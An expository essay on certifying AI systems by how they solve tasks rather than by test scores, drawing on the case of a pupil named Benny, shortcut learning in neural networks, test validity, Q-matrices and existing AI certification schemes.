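# Certifying AI systems by how they solve tasks rather than by their scores

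## What a score leaves out

AI developers judge their systems largely by test scores. A score is the share of test items that a system answers correctly. A score of 92 percent doesn't show how the system reached its answers, or whether it will keep answering correctly when the questions change. In certification by strategy, a certifier collects evidence about the procedure behind the answers and vouches for the system only if that procedure will work reliably in use. The certifier might work for a regulator, an auditor or a hospital that wants to buy the system. Most of the methods come from educational measurement, the field that designs and analyses tests for students, because teachers faced the same problem first.

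### A pupil who passed

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger met while visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who needed remedial teaching. Benny's teacher, however, considered him one of her best mathematics pupils, and he was in a small group that had finished more units of the course than the rest of the class.

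The course was Individually Prescribed Instruction, or IPI. Each pupil worked alone through a sequence of narrowly defined objectives and took tests along the way. The pass mark was 80 to 85 percent, depending on the test, and Benny needed 80 percent. According to Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, a pupil who reached the mark moved on, and a pupil who fell short did extra exercises on the missed items and retook the test.

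To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point. For 2/10, he added 2 + 10 to get 12 and wrote 1.2. He turned 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all into 1.5. He knew that his method made different fractions equal and saw nothing wrong with that. He also thought .5 could be 3/2, 2/3 or any other fraction whose two numbers add up to 5.

Benny's rule for arithmetic with decimals is more instructive because it is partly right. He ignored the decimal points, worked with the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem and gave the answer the same number of places. This is the textbook rule for multiplication, but he also used it for addition and subtraction.

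| Problem | Working under Benny's rule | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | 7 × 5 = 35, two places | .35 | .35 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, three places | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | 3 + 4 = 7, two places | .07 | .7 |
| 4 + 1.6 | 4 + 16 = 20, one place | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 748 − 7 = 741, two places | 7.41 | .48 |

A pupil using Benny's rule would score 80 percent on a ten-item test with eight multiplications and two additions, and would pass. So would a pupil who understands decimals but makes two careless slips.

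The answer key, which listed one answer per problem, also helped him. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and that the teacher's aide would mark one of them wrong if the key listed the other. From this he concluded that his wrong answers were right answers in the wrong form. He thought 2 + .8 = 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 = 2 8/10 were both true, and that only the key determined which answer was acceptable for a given problem. When he scored below 80 percent on a test, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to fit. He called the whole process a "wild goose chase". Erlwanger gives no item-by-item record of the tests, so nobody can tell how much of Benny's success came from rules that happened to work and how much came from changing his answers this way.

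Benny's teacher could not see his rules in his scores and learned little about them in other ways. The aide compared his answers with the key and handed the work straight back to him, and he spoke to his teacher only when he wanted a test, a new assignment or help. Erlwanger found the rules by asking Benny how he got his answers, without teaching him or hinting at which ones were right. The replies also ruled out guessing, because Benny applied his methods consistently, could justify them, and kept to them under pressure.

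Benny's rules were hard to remove. Erlwanger gave him remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks, and afterwards Benny seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, he converted 29/10 and 8/100 correctly, but he said that 4/11 could not be done because "You can only work with 10", and he again gave .07 as the answer to .3 + .4. A retest that only asked him to convert tenths and hundredths would have wrongly suggested that the lessons had worked.

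Benny's case alone cannot show how common such cases are. Leatham and Winiecke traced 253 publications that cite the study of him, and about a quarter of the citations use it as evidence that correct answers do not imply understanding. They defend that use because the case is as much about how a course assesses learning as it is about Benny. One case does show that a long record of passes is compatible with rules that fail on the next problem, and that narrower conclusion is enough for a certifier.

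### Strategies, sound and otherwise

The following terms apply to both Benny and a machine. A *skill* is one of the abilities an item requires, such as lining up decimal places, and is known in the measurement literature as an attribute. A *strategy* is the procedure a solver uses to get from a task to an answer, and the *intended strategy* is the one the test's designers meant solvers to use. A *sound strategy* gives right answers under all the conditions a certificate covers, whether or not it is the intended one. A *shortcut* gives right answers on the test but fails under some of those conditions.

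Whether a method is sound therefore depends on what the certificate covers. Benny's habit of counting decimal places is sound if the certificate covers only multiplying decimals, but it is a shortcut if the certificate also covers adding them.

A strategy can also be sound without being the intended one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, that adds numbers by a general method unlike any that people use. Unlike a model that had memorised a huge table of sums, it could also solve new ones. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this model is competent at addition because competence depends on whether the method is robust and general. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a different strategy must be a worse one. A certifier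 who insisted on the intended strategy would fail such a system for no practical reason.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between a test result and an ability with two terms that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know unsupported objects fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

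Performance and competence can differ in either direction. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats, and so performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who fails because of nerves. They also restate the distinction without relying on any claim about what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

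Language models can perform best under conditions surprisingly different from those of the test. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or a different order of examples, have moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a comparison in which people beat language models at long sentences with nested clauses, after the people had received instructions, practice and feedback and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

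It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Language models did well on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models do badly without a tool for running code. The drop alone does not favour either explanation, so deciding between them requires testing the counting separately.

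But a certifier cannot excuse every failure this way, because users depend on how the system actually performs. If the certificate covers untidy prompts and the system fails on them, the system should not be certified, whatever it can do under ideal conditions.

### How networks come to learn shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) offers one explanation for many odd failures of AI systems. A neural network is a program with a large number of adjustable internal values, and training changes those values until the outputs match the answers on a set of examples. The network can use any feature that separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and once it has found a simple one, the usual measure of error does little to make training find others. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures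 of moons. The stars always stood at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so a rule based on position fitted the examples as well as a rule based on shape, and the network learned the one based on position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Larger datasets rarely remove such cues, and the same kind of failure occurs outside the laboratory. A system for finding pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the picture, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals.

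Those examples are old and involve systems far weaker than current language models, but the mechanism persists. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, observe that training examples that encourage shortcuts reduce training error efficiently, so ordinary measures of progress do not flag them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models handle questions that need several steps, describes experiments in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts were removed.

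Making a model write out its steps does not reliably prevent shortcuts either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a signal that agreed with the right answer throughout training, then broke the link. One such signal was whether the answer fell at an even or odd position in the written-out steps. Models that worked through the full written steps often kept predicting whatever the signal indicated, while a design that hid the signal from the model was much less affected. Because the researchers planted the shortcut, the result shows how readily a model will use one, but not how common shortcuts are in ordinary training data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) reduces reliance on a shortcut by averaging a model's answers over edited versions of the question, but the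 method assumes that the user already knows the shortcut and its possible values, which Benny's teacher did not.

Geirhos and colleagues, adapting a rule from animal psychology, recommend against crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf object to one-sided doubt and want experiments to settle each case. The two positions conflict less for a certifier than for a scientist, because whoever asks for a certificate carries the burden of proof. If nobody has tested whether the system used a shortcut, the certifier has good reason to withhold the certificate but little reason to announce that the system lacks the ability.

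### Validity and response processes

Benny's scores were accurate, since he did match the key on 80 percent of the items. The mistake was concluding that he had mastered decimals. That conclusion lacked what educational measurement calls *validity*, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test is therefore never valid in itself. The same mathematics test might support placing a student in a course but not awarding a diploma.

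The main reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition distinguishes five sources of validity evidence. Lin has applied all five to language models that take psychological tests and lists what can go wrong under each.

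| Source of evidence | What it concerns | A failure Lin describes in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the items cover the subject | Questionnaire items appear word for word in the training data |
| Response processes | Whether test-takers do what the interpretation assumes | The position of a multiple-choice option affects the answer |
| Internal structure | Whether answers hang together as theory predicts | A questionnaire on five personality traits yields three or seven |
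| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with other measures as expected | A model that rates itself conscientious shows no such pattern in its tasks |
| Consequences of testing | What follows from using the scores | Researchers mistake biases in the training data for stable traits |

Certification by strategy depends most on response processes. *Think Alouds* (Bostic, 2021) defines these, for people, as the mental actions they use to think about an item and answer it. For machines, Lin asks for evidence that the mechanisms producing the outputs match the processes the interpretation assumes. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, the evidence has to show that test-takers reason about the problem instead of running a memorised routine that works only on those items. Investigators gather this evidence by asking people about their strategies, keeping successive drafts,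 or timing responses and tracking eye movements.

The Standards did not list this kind of evidence as a separate source until the 1999 edition, twenty-six years after Erlwanger published his interviews, according to *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014). The editions of 1954, 1966 and 1974 did not treat it as a category, and the 1985 edition mentioned it as part of another category. Even after 1999, few people collected it. One review that Padilla and Benítez cite found it in 1.8 percent of papers on test validity, and their own search of the literature after 1999 found 63 studies.

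Some of that neglect is reasonable. The Standards do not require process evidence for every test, since many problems have several good solutions and the tester may only care whether the answer is right. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that diagnoses correctly if the test covered every condition in which people will use the system. Tests seldom do, so a certifier who vouches for the untested cases needs some reason to expect the right answers to continue, and the system's strategy provides one.

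AI researchers have begun to consider the wider idea of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on tests of language models and called for better evidence that the scores reflect the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Lin cautions researchers who borrow from psychology that evidence supporting an interpretation of people's scores does not carry over to machines, because what a score could mean depends on who or what took the test.

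### The certifier's work, in order

The certifier first writes a claim that states the tasks, the conditions and what would count as a sound strategy. The claims "multiplies decimals" and "does arithmetic with decimals" would have led to opposite verdicts on Benny. Next, the certifier lists the skills the tasks require and links them to test items in a table called the Q-matrix. A statistical model can then use this table and a record of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the solver has. Researchers built such models for students, so the certifier has to check whether they still work for language models.

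Estimates of that kind depend on the quality of the items behind them, so the certifier writes items on which a sound strategy and a suspected shortcut give different answers. To detect Benny's rule, for example, the certifier would use .3 + .4, which the rule gets wrong, rather than .7 × .5, which it gets right. The certifier next examines explanations, written work and logs, the closest equivalent to Erlwanger's interviews. This kind of evidence includes the think-aloud sessions that educators hold with pupils and studies that ask models for the rule behind their answers to the ConceptARC visual puzzles. A system's account of its own working may be false, so the certifier also examines the network's internal computations, which no teacher can do with a pupil. Finally, the certifier decides whether to certify the system and for how long, given that developers update their models and users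 make new kinds of requests.

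## Deciding what the certificate should claim

A certifier cannot check the claim "the system is good at reading chest X-rays", because almost any test result is compatible with it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. A certifier who sees the results before setting the criteria can easily write a claim around whatever the system happened to do well. NTIA also holds developers responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, so a claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

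### The form of the claim

A claim about strategy can take this form:

> This version of the system solves tasks of type T by a strategy in set A, and not by one in set B, under conditions C.

Set A contains the strategies the certifier has good reason to consider sound, and set B contains the shortcuts the certifier knows of or suspects.

"This version" has to cover how the network is run as well as the network itself. Millière and Rathkopf discuss Huginn-0125, an experimental language model that can refine its internal state a chosen number of times before it answers. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds had changed. A certificate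 for the longer setting would not cover a cheaper service that runs the same model on the shorter one.

The certificate should also specify the type of task. A claim that a model has mastered subject-verb agreement, for example, could refer to two different abilities. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and separately measured which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. Software for marking pupils' grammar needs the ability measured by the first test, while software for drafting letters needs the ability measured by the second.

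A network can also use strategies from both sets at once. Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that after a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised still interfered with new problems until further training removed them. Zhong and colleagues found several methods running side by side even in fully trained networks. A certificate that says "not by one in set B" therefore needs to specify how often a shortcut may change the answer before the claim fails.

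The conditions determine which set each strategy belongs in, as they did for Benny's rule about decimal places. A developer can turn a shortcut into a sound strategy by narrowing C. This is honest as long as the buyer knows the narrower conditions and can keep to them.

### A claim for a chest X-ray reader

The pneumonia system that recognised hospitals partly from a metal token shows what a certifier of X-ray readers should worry about. A full claim for such a reader might run as follows, with illustrative numbers:

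> Version 2.1 of the reader, with the network, image processing and decision threshold on file, decides whether a frontal chest X-ray shows signs of pneumonia. Its answer depends on the appearance of the lungs and the tissue around them, whether or not a radiologist would use the same features. It does not depend on which hospital or scanner produced the image, on markers, text or borders, or on tubes and other signs of treatment. Changing any of these while leaving the lungs as they are alters the answer in fewer than 1 in 200 images. The claim covers patients aged 18 or over at any hospital that uses one of the listed scanners, including hospitals that supplied no training images, if 2 to 30 percent of the patients scanned have pneumonia. At each hospital in the test, the reader finds at least 90 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags at most 10 percent of other patients. The claim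 does not cover images that fail the scanner's quality check.

A certifier could refute this claim by pasting one hospital's marker onto another hospital's images and finding that too many answers change. Poor accuracy at a new hospital would also refute it, though it would not show which strategy caused the errors. The claim needs accuracy figures because a system could look only at lung tissue and still often be wrong.

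The reader should not use the hospital's identity, even though a sensible doctor takes into account that pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. The reader learned those rates from the hospitals in its training data, and they do not apply to other hospitals. Even at a hospital in the training data, the doctor already knows roughly how common pneumonia is and would count that information twice if the reader's answer included it too.

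### When a score is enough

Testing a claim about how a system solves tasks takes much more work than computing a score, so the certifier needs a reason to make that claim. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based only on outcomes. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. The statistical tool RoMA then estimates the failure rate without access to the network's internals.

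RoMA takes one input, makes many copies with random changes up to a set limit, and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those confidences follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause an error. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

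Certifying a system by its score is reasonable when the certifier can sample the conditions it will work in. For example, if a machine sorts the same kinds of parcels in one warehouse every day, and staff notice and correct its mistakes, a good score on a fair sample of those parcels is enough, even if the machine's strategy is strange.

The case for examining strategies is stronger when conditions will change. A tester who makes small random changes to one hospital's X-rays will not reproduce another hospital's equipment and patients, no matter how many changes they make. Levy and Perl acknowledge that statistical verification depends on the quality of its sampling. A certifier who cannot sample future conditions therefore has to examine the strategy as well.

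Scores also make it hard to rule out rare but serious failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Levy and Perl cite an aviation limit of one failure in a billion working hours for functions such as flight control. Showing that a system meets this limit with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. RoMA needs far fewer trials because it extrapolates from the bell curve, but its result depends on the shape of the curve's far end, where the tester has few or no observations. Levy and Perl concede that the bell curve assumption does not always hold, for instance when language models read text with random typing errors. Knowing the system's strategy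 cannot replace the missing trials, but it can show the tester which unusual inputs are most likely to cause a failure.

The strategy matters for a different reason when people rely on the system's explanations. Suppose the X-ray reader highlights a patch of lung and a doctor uses the highlight to decide whether to overrule the reader's answer. If that answer came from the hospital's marker, the doctor may accept a wrong answer because the highlighted patch looks suspicious. Even if the reader's overall accuracy were excellent, the highlight would still mislead the doctor in the cases where help matters most.

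### When an output check is enough

In 2026, AI systems proved new mathematical results in forms that a computer can check. A system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true given those axioms, whether the system found the proof through insight, by adapting an old argument or by trying millions of combinations. A certifier who only wants to know whether the theorem holds therefore doesn't need to know how the system found the proof.

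Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the mathematicians meant, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. The check also covers only the proof, not the system that wrote it. A system that fails nine times out of ten is usable if the kernel rejects every failure, but its accepted proofs are no reason to trust an argument it writes in ordinary English. A mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true still cares how the argument goes.

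Few other tasks have such a complete check. A computer program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input they left out, so passing them is closer to a good score than to a proof. There is no kernel for chest X-rays, where the doctor wants the reader's answer because the diagnosis is uncertain.

### Sound but unfamiliar strategies

The main objection to certifying systems by strategy is that certifiers will approve strategies they recognise and reject unfamiliar ones that are better. Millière and Rathkopf, who gave the example of the model with its own method of addition, call this kind of error *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of judging language models by human standards without justifying those standards.

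Millière and Rathkopf also respond to the defence that human thinking is a fair yardstick because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from text that people wrote. They accept human thinking as a starting point for the search. A researcher can look first for the strategies that people use, as long as the definition of the ability does not require them. If the definition includes facts about how human brains carry out the task, a machine fails whatever the experiments show. For the same reason, a certifier should not define set A as "reads the image as a radiologist does".

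A real network shows how easily an examiner can miss an unfamiliar solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers removed all games with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, from its training data, and the model still made legal moves in those games.

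Li and colleagues looked for a record of the board inside the network by training probes, small separate models that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes made many errors. More complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but a complex probe may work out part of the answer itself, so it remained unclear how much of the record was in the network. Nanda and colleagues then used simple probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these succeeded. The network had tracked the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", so an examiner who tested only for "black" and "white" could have wrongly concluded that it had no clear record of the board.

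The opposite mistake is also possible. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a familiar-looking feature inside a network even when it contributes little to the network's answers. So researchers can't conclude from a human-like feature alone that the system uses a human-like strategy, or from an unfamiliar one that it uses a shortcut.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats successful output as only one part of the evidence for a cognitive ability, because very different systems can give the same outputs. The paper is about abilities in the human or biological sense, which a certifier does not need to establish. Two systems that give the same right answers under every condition in the certificate deserve the same certificate, however differently they work. But two systems that agree on the whole test may disagree on cases outside it, so the argument supports examining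 a system's strategies, though not preferring human ones.

### Checklists that penalise experts

Medical schools have had the same problem examining people. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates carry out a set task at each of several stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may tick off steps on a checklist or give an overall rating. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported that experienced doctors could score below trainees on the checklists. The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis and lose a mark for every question they skip.

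Later work makes the finding look less general. Wood and Pugh point out that the belief rests mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal medicine residents in their first four postgraduate years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose without checklist scores at only one. The residents were all still in training, so the study does not show what happens to doctors with decades of practice, who seem the most likely to skip steps.

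Other results vary with the checklist's design. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three scoring methods. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item scale of broader competencies. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians who performed heart scans, both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise. The researchers suggest their checklist worked because examiners graded each item on a five-point scale instead of marking it done or not done.

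A checklist of customary steps can penalise experts, though the evidence does not show that checklists generally do. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* finds no single best way to score an OSCE and recommends checklist items that are relevant, based on evidence and able to distinguish good performance from bad. A certifier can apply the same test to set A. "Compares the left lung with the right" describes what a careful radiologist does, but a reader that skips the comparison may be just as accurate. "Gives the same answer when the hospital's marker changes" belongs in the claim because a reader that fails it will make mistakes at other hospitals.

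### Asking for soundness instead of resemblance

The right reply to the objection is to require a sound strategy without requiring it to resemble a human one, though this is harder to apply than it looks. The X-ray claim, for example, allows any use of lung tissue, "whether or not a radiologist would use the same features".

The certifier still needs an argument that the strategy will work under untested conditions. For familiar strategies, much of that argument already exists. Doctors know why pneumonia makes part of a lung look denser on an X-ray, and why it does so in every hospital. Nobody has yet made that kind of argument for an unfamiliar strategy.

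Suppose the reader relies on a fine texture in the image that no radiologist can see. The texture might come from fluid in the lung, or from the way one manufacturer's scanners compress their images. Both explanations could fit the original test results. The certifier can tell them apart by checking whether the texture appears on other manufacturers' scanners, whether it agrees with later laboratory results, and whether it disappears when patients recover. If it behaves like a sign of disease in all these tests, it belongs in set A even though no person could use it.

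Some strategies will remain in neither set because nobody can describe them well enough to test them. The certifier should then withhold the certificate, and the developer can return with better evidence or a narrower claim. This puts unfamiliar strategies at a disadvantage, since their developers have to produce evidence that others can take from a textbook, and some good systems will wait longer for approval. But the disadvantage lasts only until the developers supply that evidence, whereas a rule that demanded resemblance would reject those systems permanently.

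Resemblance is a legitimate requirement in one situation, when a doctor must follow the reader's reasoning to catch its errors. A sound strategy is then not enough if no doctor can follow it. The certificate should state separately that users can understand the strategy. Otherwise a developer could not tell whether the certifier rejected the system because it makes mistakes or because its users cannot check it.

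### What existing schemes examine

Certifying how developers built a system is different from certifying how the system solves tasks. A developer can document its data, follow every procedure and test thoroughly, and still produce a network that relies on a hospital's marker, just as Benny's rules went undetected in a carefully structured course.

The French national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the process of building an AI system. Its *Certification of processes for AI* covers the design, development, evaluation and maintenance of systems that use machine learning. Auditors examine such things as the quality of databases and the choice of evaluation methods. They return after 12 and 24 months and consider renewal after three years. LNE states that the standard does not set requirements for the AI functions themselves. The certificate can give a buyer confidence in the developer's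 methods, including plans for handling a decline in performance, but it does not show what the finished network relies on.

Aviation guidance comes somewhat closer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It covers assurance of the learning process, explainability, human factors and the reduction of remaining risks. The challenges it lists include preventing unintended behaviour and coping with people's limited ability to understand the software. Work on either could produce evidence about strategies. The paper is a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a plan for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them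 to each area of aviation.

The AI Act uses *conformity assessment*, a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes the plan as it stood shortly before the Act became final. Assessors would check high-risk systems for properties such as transparency, accuracy and robustness, and an outside body would have to assess certain systems. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's finding that providers will largely certify themselves, and they add that the Act does not define acceptable risk in numbers. Robustness tests can expose a shortcut if the tester happens to vary the right feature, but a robustness requirement does not oblige anyone to identify the strategy a system uses.

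Illinois has chosen to audit companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on July 6, 2026, and it is the first US state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, but has no duty to examine how a model solves tasks. A developer could promise in its framework to collect evidence about its models' strategies. Since the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, the auditor would then have to check whether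 the developer had kept that promise.

Going by their published outlines, none of these schemes asks an assessor to name permitted and forbidden strategies and check which ones a system uses, though other schemes may already do so. The closest is the Swiss scheme that Denzel and colleagues are developing, which links more than 230 certification objectives to about 250 ways of meeting them. They designed it partly because they found existing programmes, including LNE's, detailed about processes but vague about technical methods for evaluating a system. The scheme's methods include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, and surrogate models, simpler models that imitate the original closely enough that people can study them instead.

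Denzel and colleagues use these methods to make a system transparent, which is a different goal from showing that its strategy is sound. One of their examples is a network that classifies pictures of skin lesions. Suppose a saliency map showed that such a network relied on the rulers doctors tend to place beside lesions they already suspect. The map would help make the network transparent, because users could see what it was doing. But the same evidence would refute a claim that its strategy is sound, if the certifier had put reliance on rulers in set B.

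## Listing the skills and linking them to test items

After writing the claim, the certifier builds the *Q-matrix*, a table that links skills to test items. It has one row per item and one column per skill. An entry is 1 if solving the item requires the skill and 0 otherwise.

Kikumi Tatsuoka developed the method at the University of Illinois in the 1980s, while studying why pupils made arithmetic mistakes. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (1987), she used the table to choose items and to predict which ones a pupil with a particular gap would miss. For instance, a pupil who can do everything except borrow should fail every item with a 1 in the borrowing column and pass the rest. Her wider method, called rule space, compared each pupil's actual answers with many such predicted patterns to find the closest match.

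### One problem, two routes

Much of the later research uses Tatsuoka's problems on subtracting fractions and mixed numbers (a mixed number is a whole number plus a fraction). For 15 of these problems, de la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, list seven skills:

1. subtracting one basic fraction from another
2. simplifying
3. separating a whole number from a fraction
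4. borrowing one from the whole number and adding it to the fraction
5. converting a whole number to a fraction
6. converting a mixed number to a fraction
7. borrowing between columns when subtracting, as in 50 − 31

To solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by borrowing, a pupil first separates the whole numbers from the fractions (skill 3) and sees that 4/12 is smaller than 7/12. The pupil then borrows one from the 4 (skill 4), which turns 4 4/12 into 3 16/12. Subtracting (skill 1) gives 1 9/12, which simplifies (skill 2) to 1 3/4.

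To solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by conversion, a pupil first rewrites both numbers as improper fractions, whose top number is larger than the bottom one (skill 6). Since 4 × 12 + 4 = 52 and 2 × 12 + 7 = 31, the problem becomes 52/12 − 31/12. Subtracting (skill 1) gives 21/12, which simplifies (skill 2) to 7/4, or 1 3/4.

| Route for 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Skill 6 | Skill 7 |
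|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Converting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So one item has two rows, and each row depends on the item's exact numbers. The row for converting has a 0 under skill 7 only because 52 − 31 needs no borrowing between columns. If the problem began with 4 2/12, the pupil would have to work out 50 − 31, which needs borrowing, and the 0 would become a 1.

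If a certifier enters only the borrowing row, the statistical model will treat correct answers from pupils who can convert but not borrow as guesses. This may have happened with 2 − 1/3. When de la Torre and Douglas allowed only the borrowing route, they estimated that pupils who lacked a required skill still got this item right 17 percent of the time. When they allowed either route, the estimate fell to 6 percent. They also offer another explanation, that their borrowing row listed a skill the item does not need.

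The estimates for the other items barely changed, and the version with one route scored better on measures that penalise complicated models. De la Torre and Douglas report 2,144 pupils, but R Documentation's *Fraction Subtraction Dataset with Different Subsets of Data and Different Q-Matrices* lists 536 for the same analysis, exactly a quarter of that number. The larger file may therefore contain each pupil four times, which would make any statistical evidence from it look stronger than it is.

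With a second row added, the model of de la Torre and Douglas treats an item as within a pupil's reach if the pupil has all the skills for at least one route. It does not estimate which route the pupil took. This is harmless here because both routes are sound. If one of them were a shortcut, the second row would only lead the model to accept answers that the certifier wants to question.

### Finding the skills

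Listing the skills usually starts with a *task analysis*, in which someone solves each problem and writes down what every step requires. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000), in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, do this for 2 1/2 + 4 2/4. They convert the mixed numbers to get 5/2 + 18/4, rewrite 5/2 as 10/4, add to get 28/4 and reduce to 7. From these steps they extract four skills: adding whole numbers, multiplying them, converting mixed numbers and dividing. They then order the skills by prerequisite. Converting 2 1/2 to 5/2 takes a multiplication and an addition, so anyone who can convert should also be able to multiply and add. Ideally the test developer does all this before writing any items.

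A task analysis describes how the analyst solves the problem, so Tatsuoka wanted several experts or master teachers to carry it out. She warned that two experts who use different methods may produce entirely different tables. Language models can now also draft these tables, and their drafts need the same checking.

Akbay, Terzi and colleagues (2018), in *Expert-Based Attribute Identification and Validation on Fraction Subtraction*, show how much the list of skills depends on what the solvers have learned. They worked with four mathematics teachers and a specialist in mathematics education to list the skills that Turkish sixth-graders need for subtracting fractions. The group read the research literature, the national curriculum and about 400 textbook and workbook problems. It listed six skills, whereas Tatsuoka had listed eight. The group dropped separating whole numbers, borrowing from them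 and borrowing between columns, because Turkish schools mainly teach pupils to convert instead. It also merged two of Tatsuoka's skills, simplifying before subtracting and reducing the answer.

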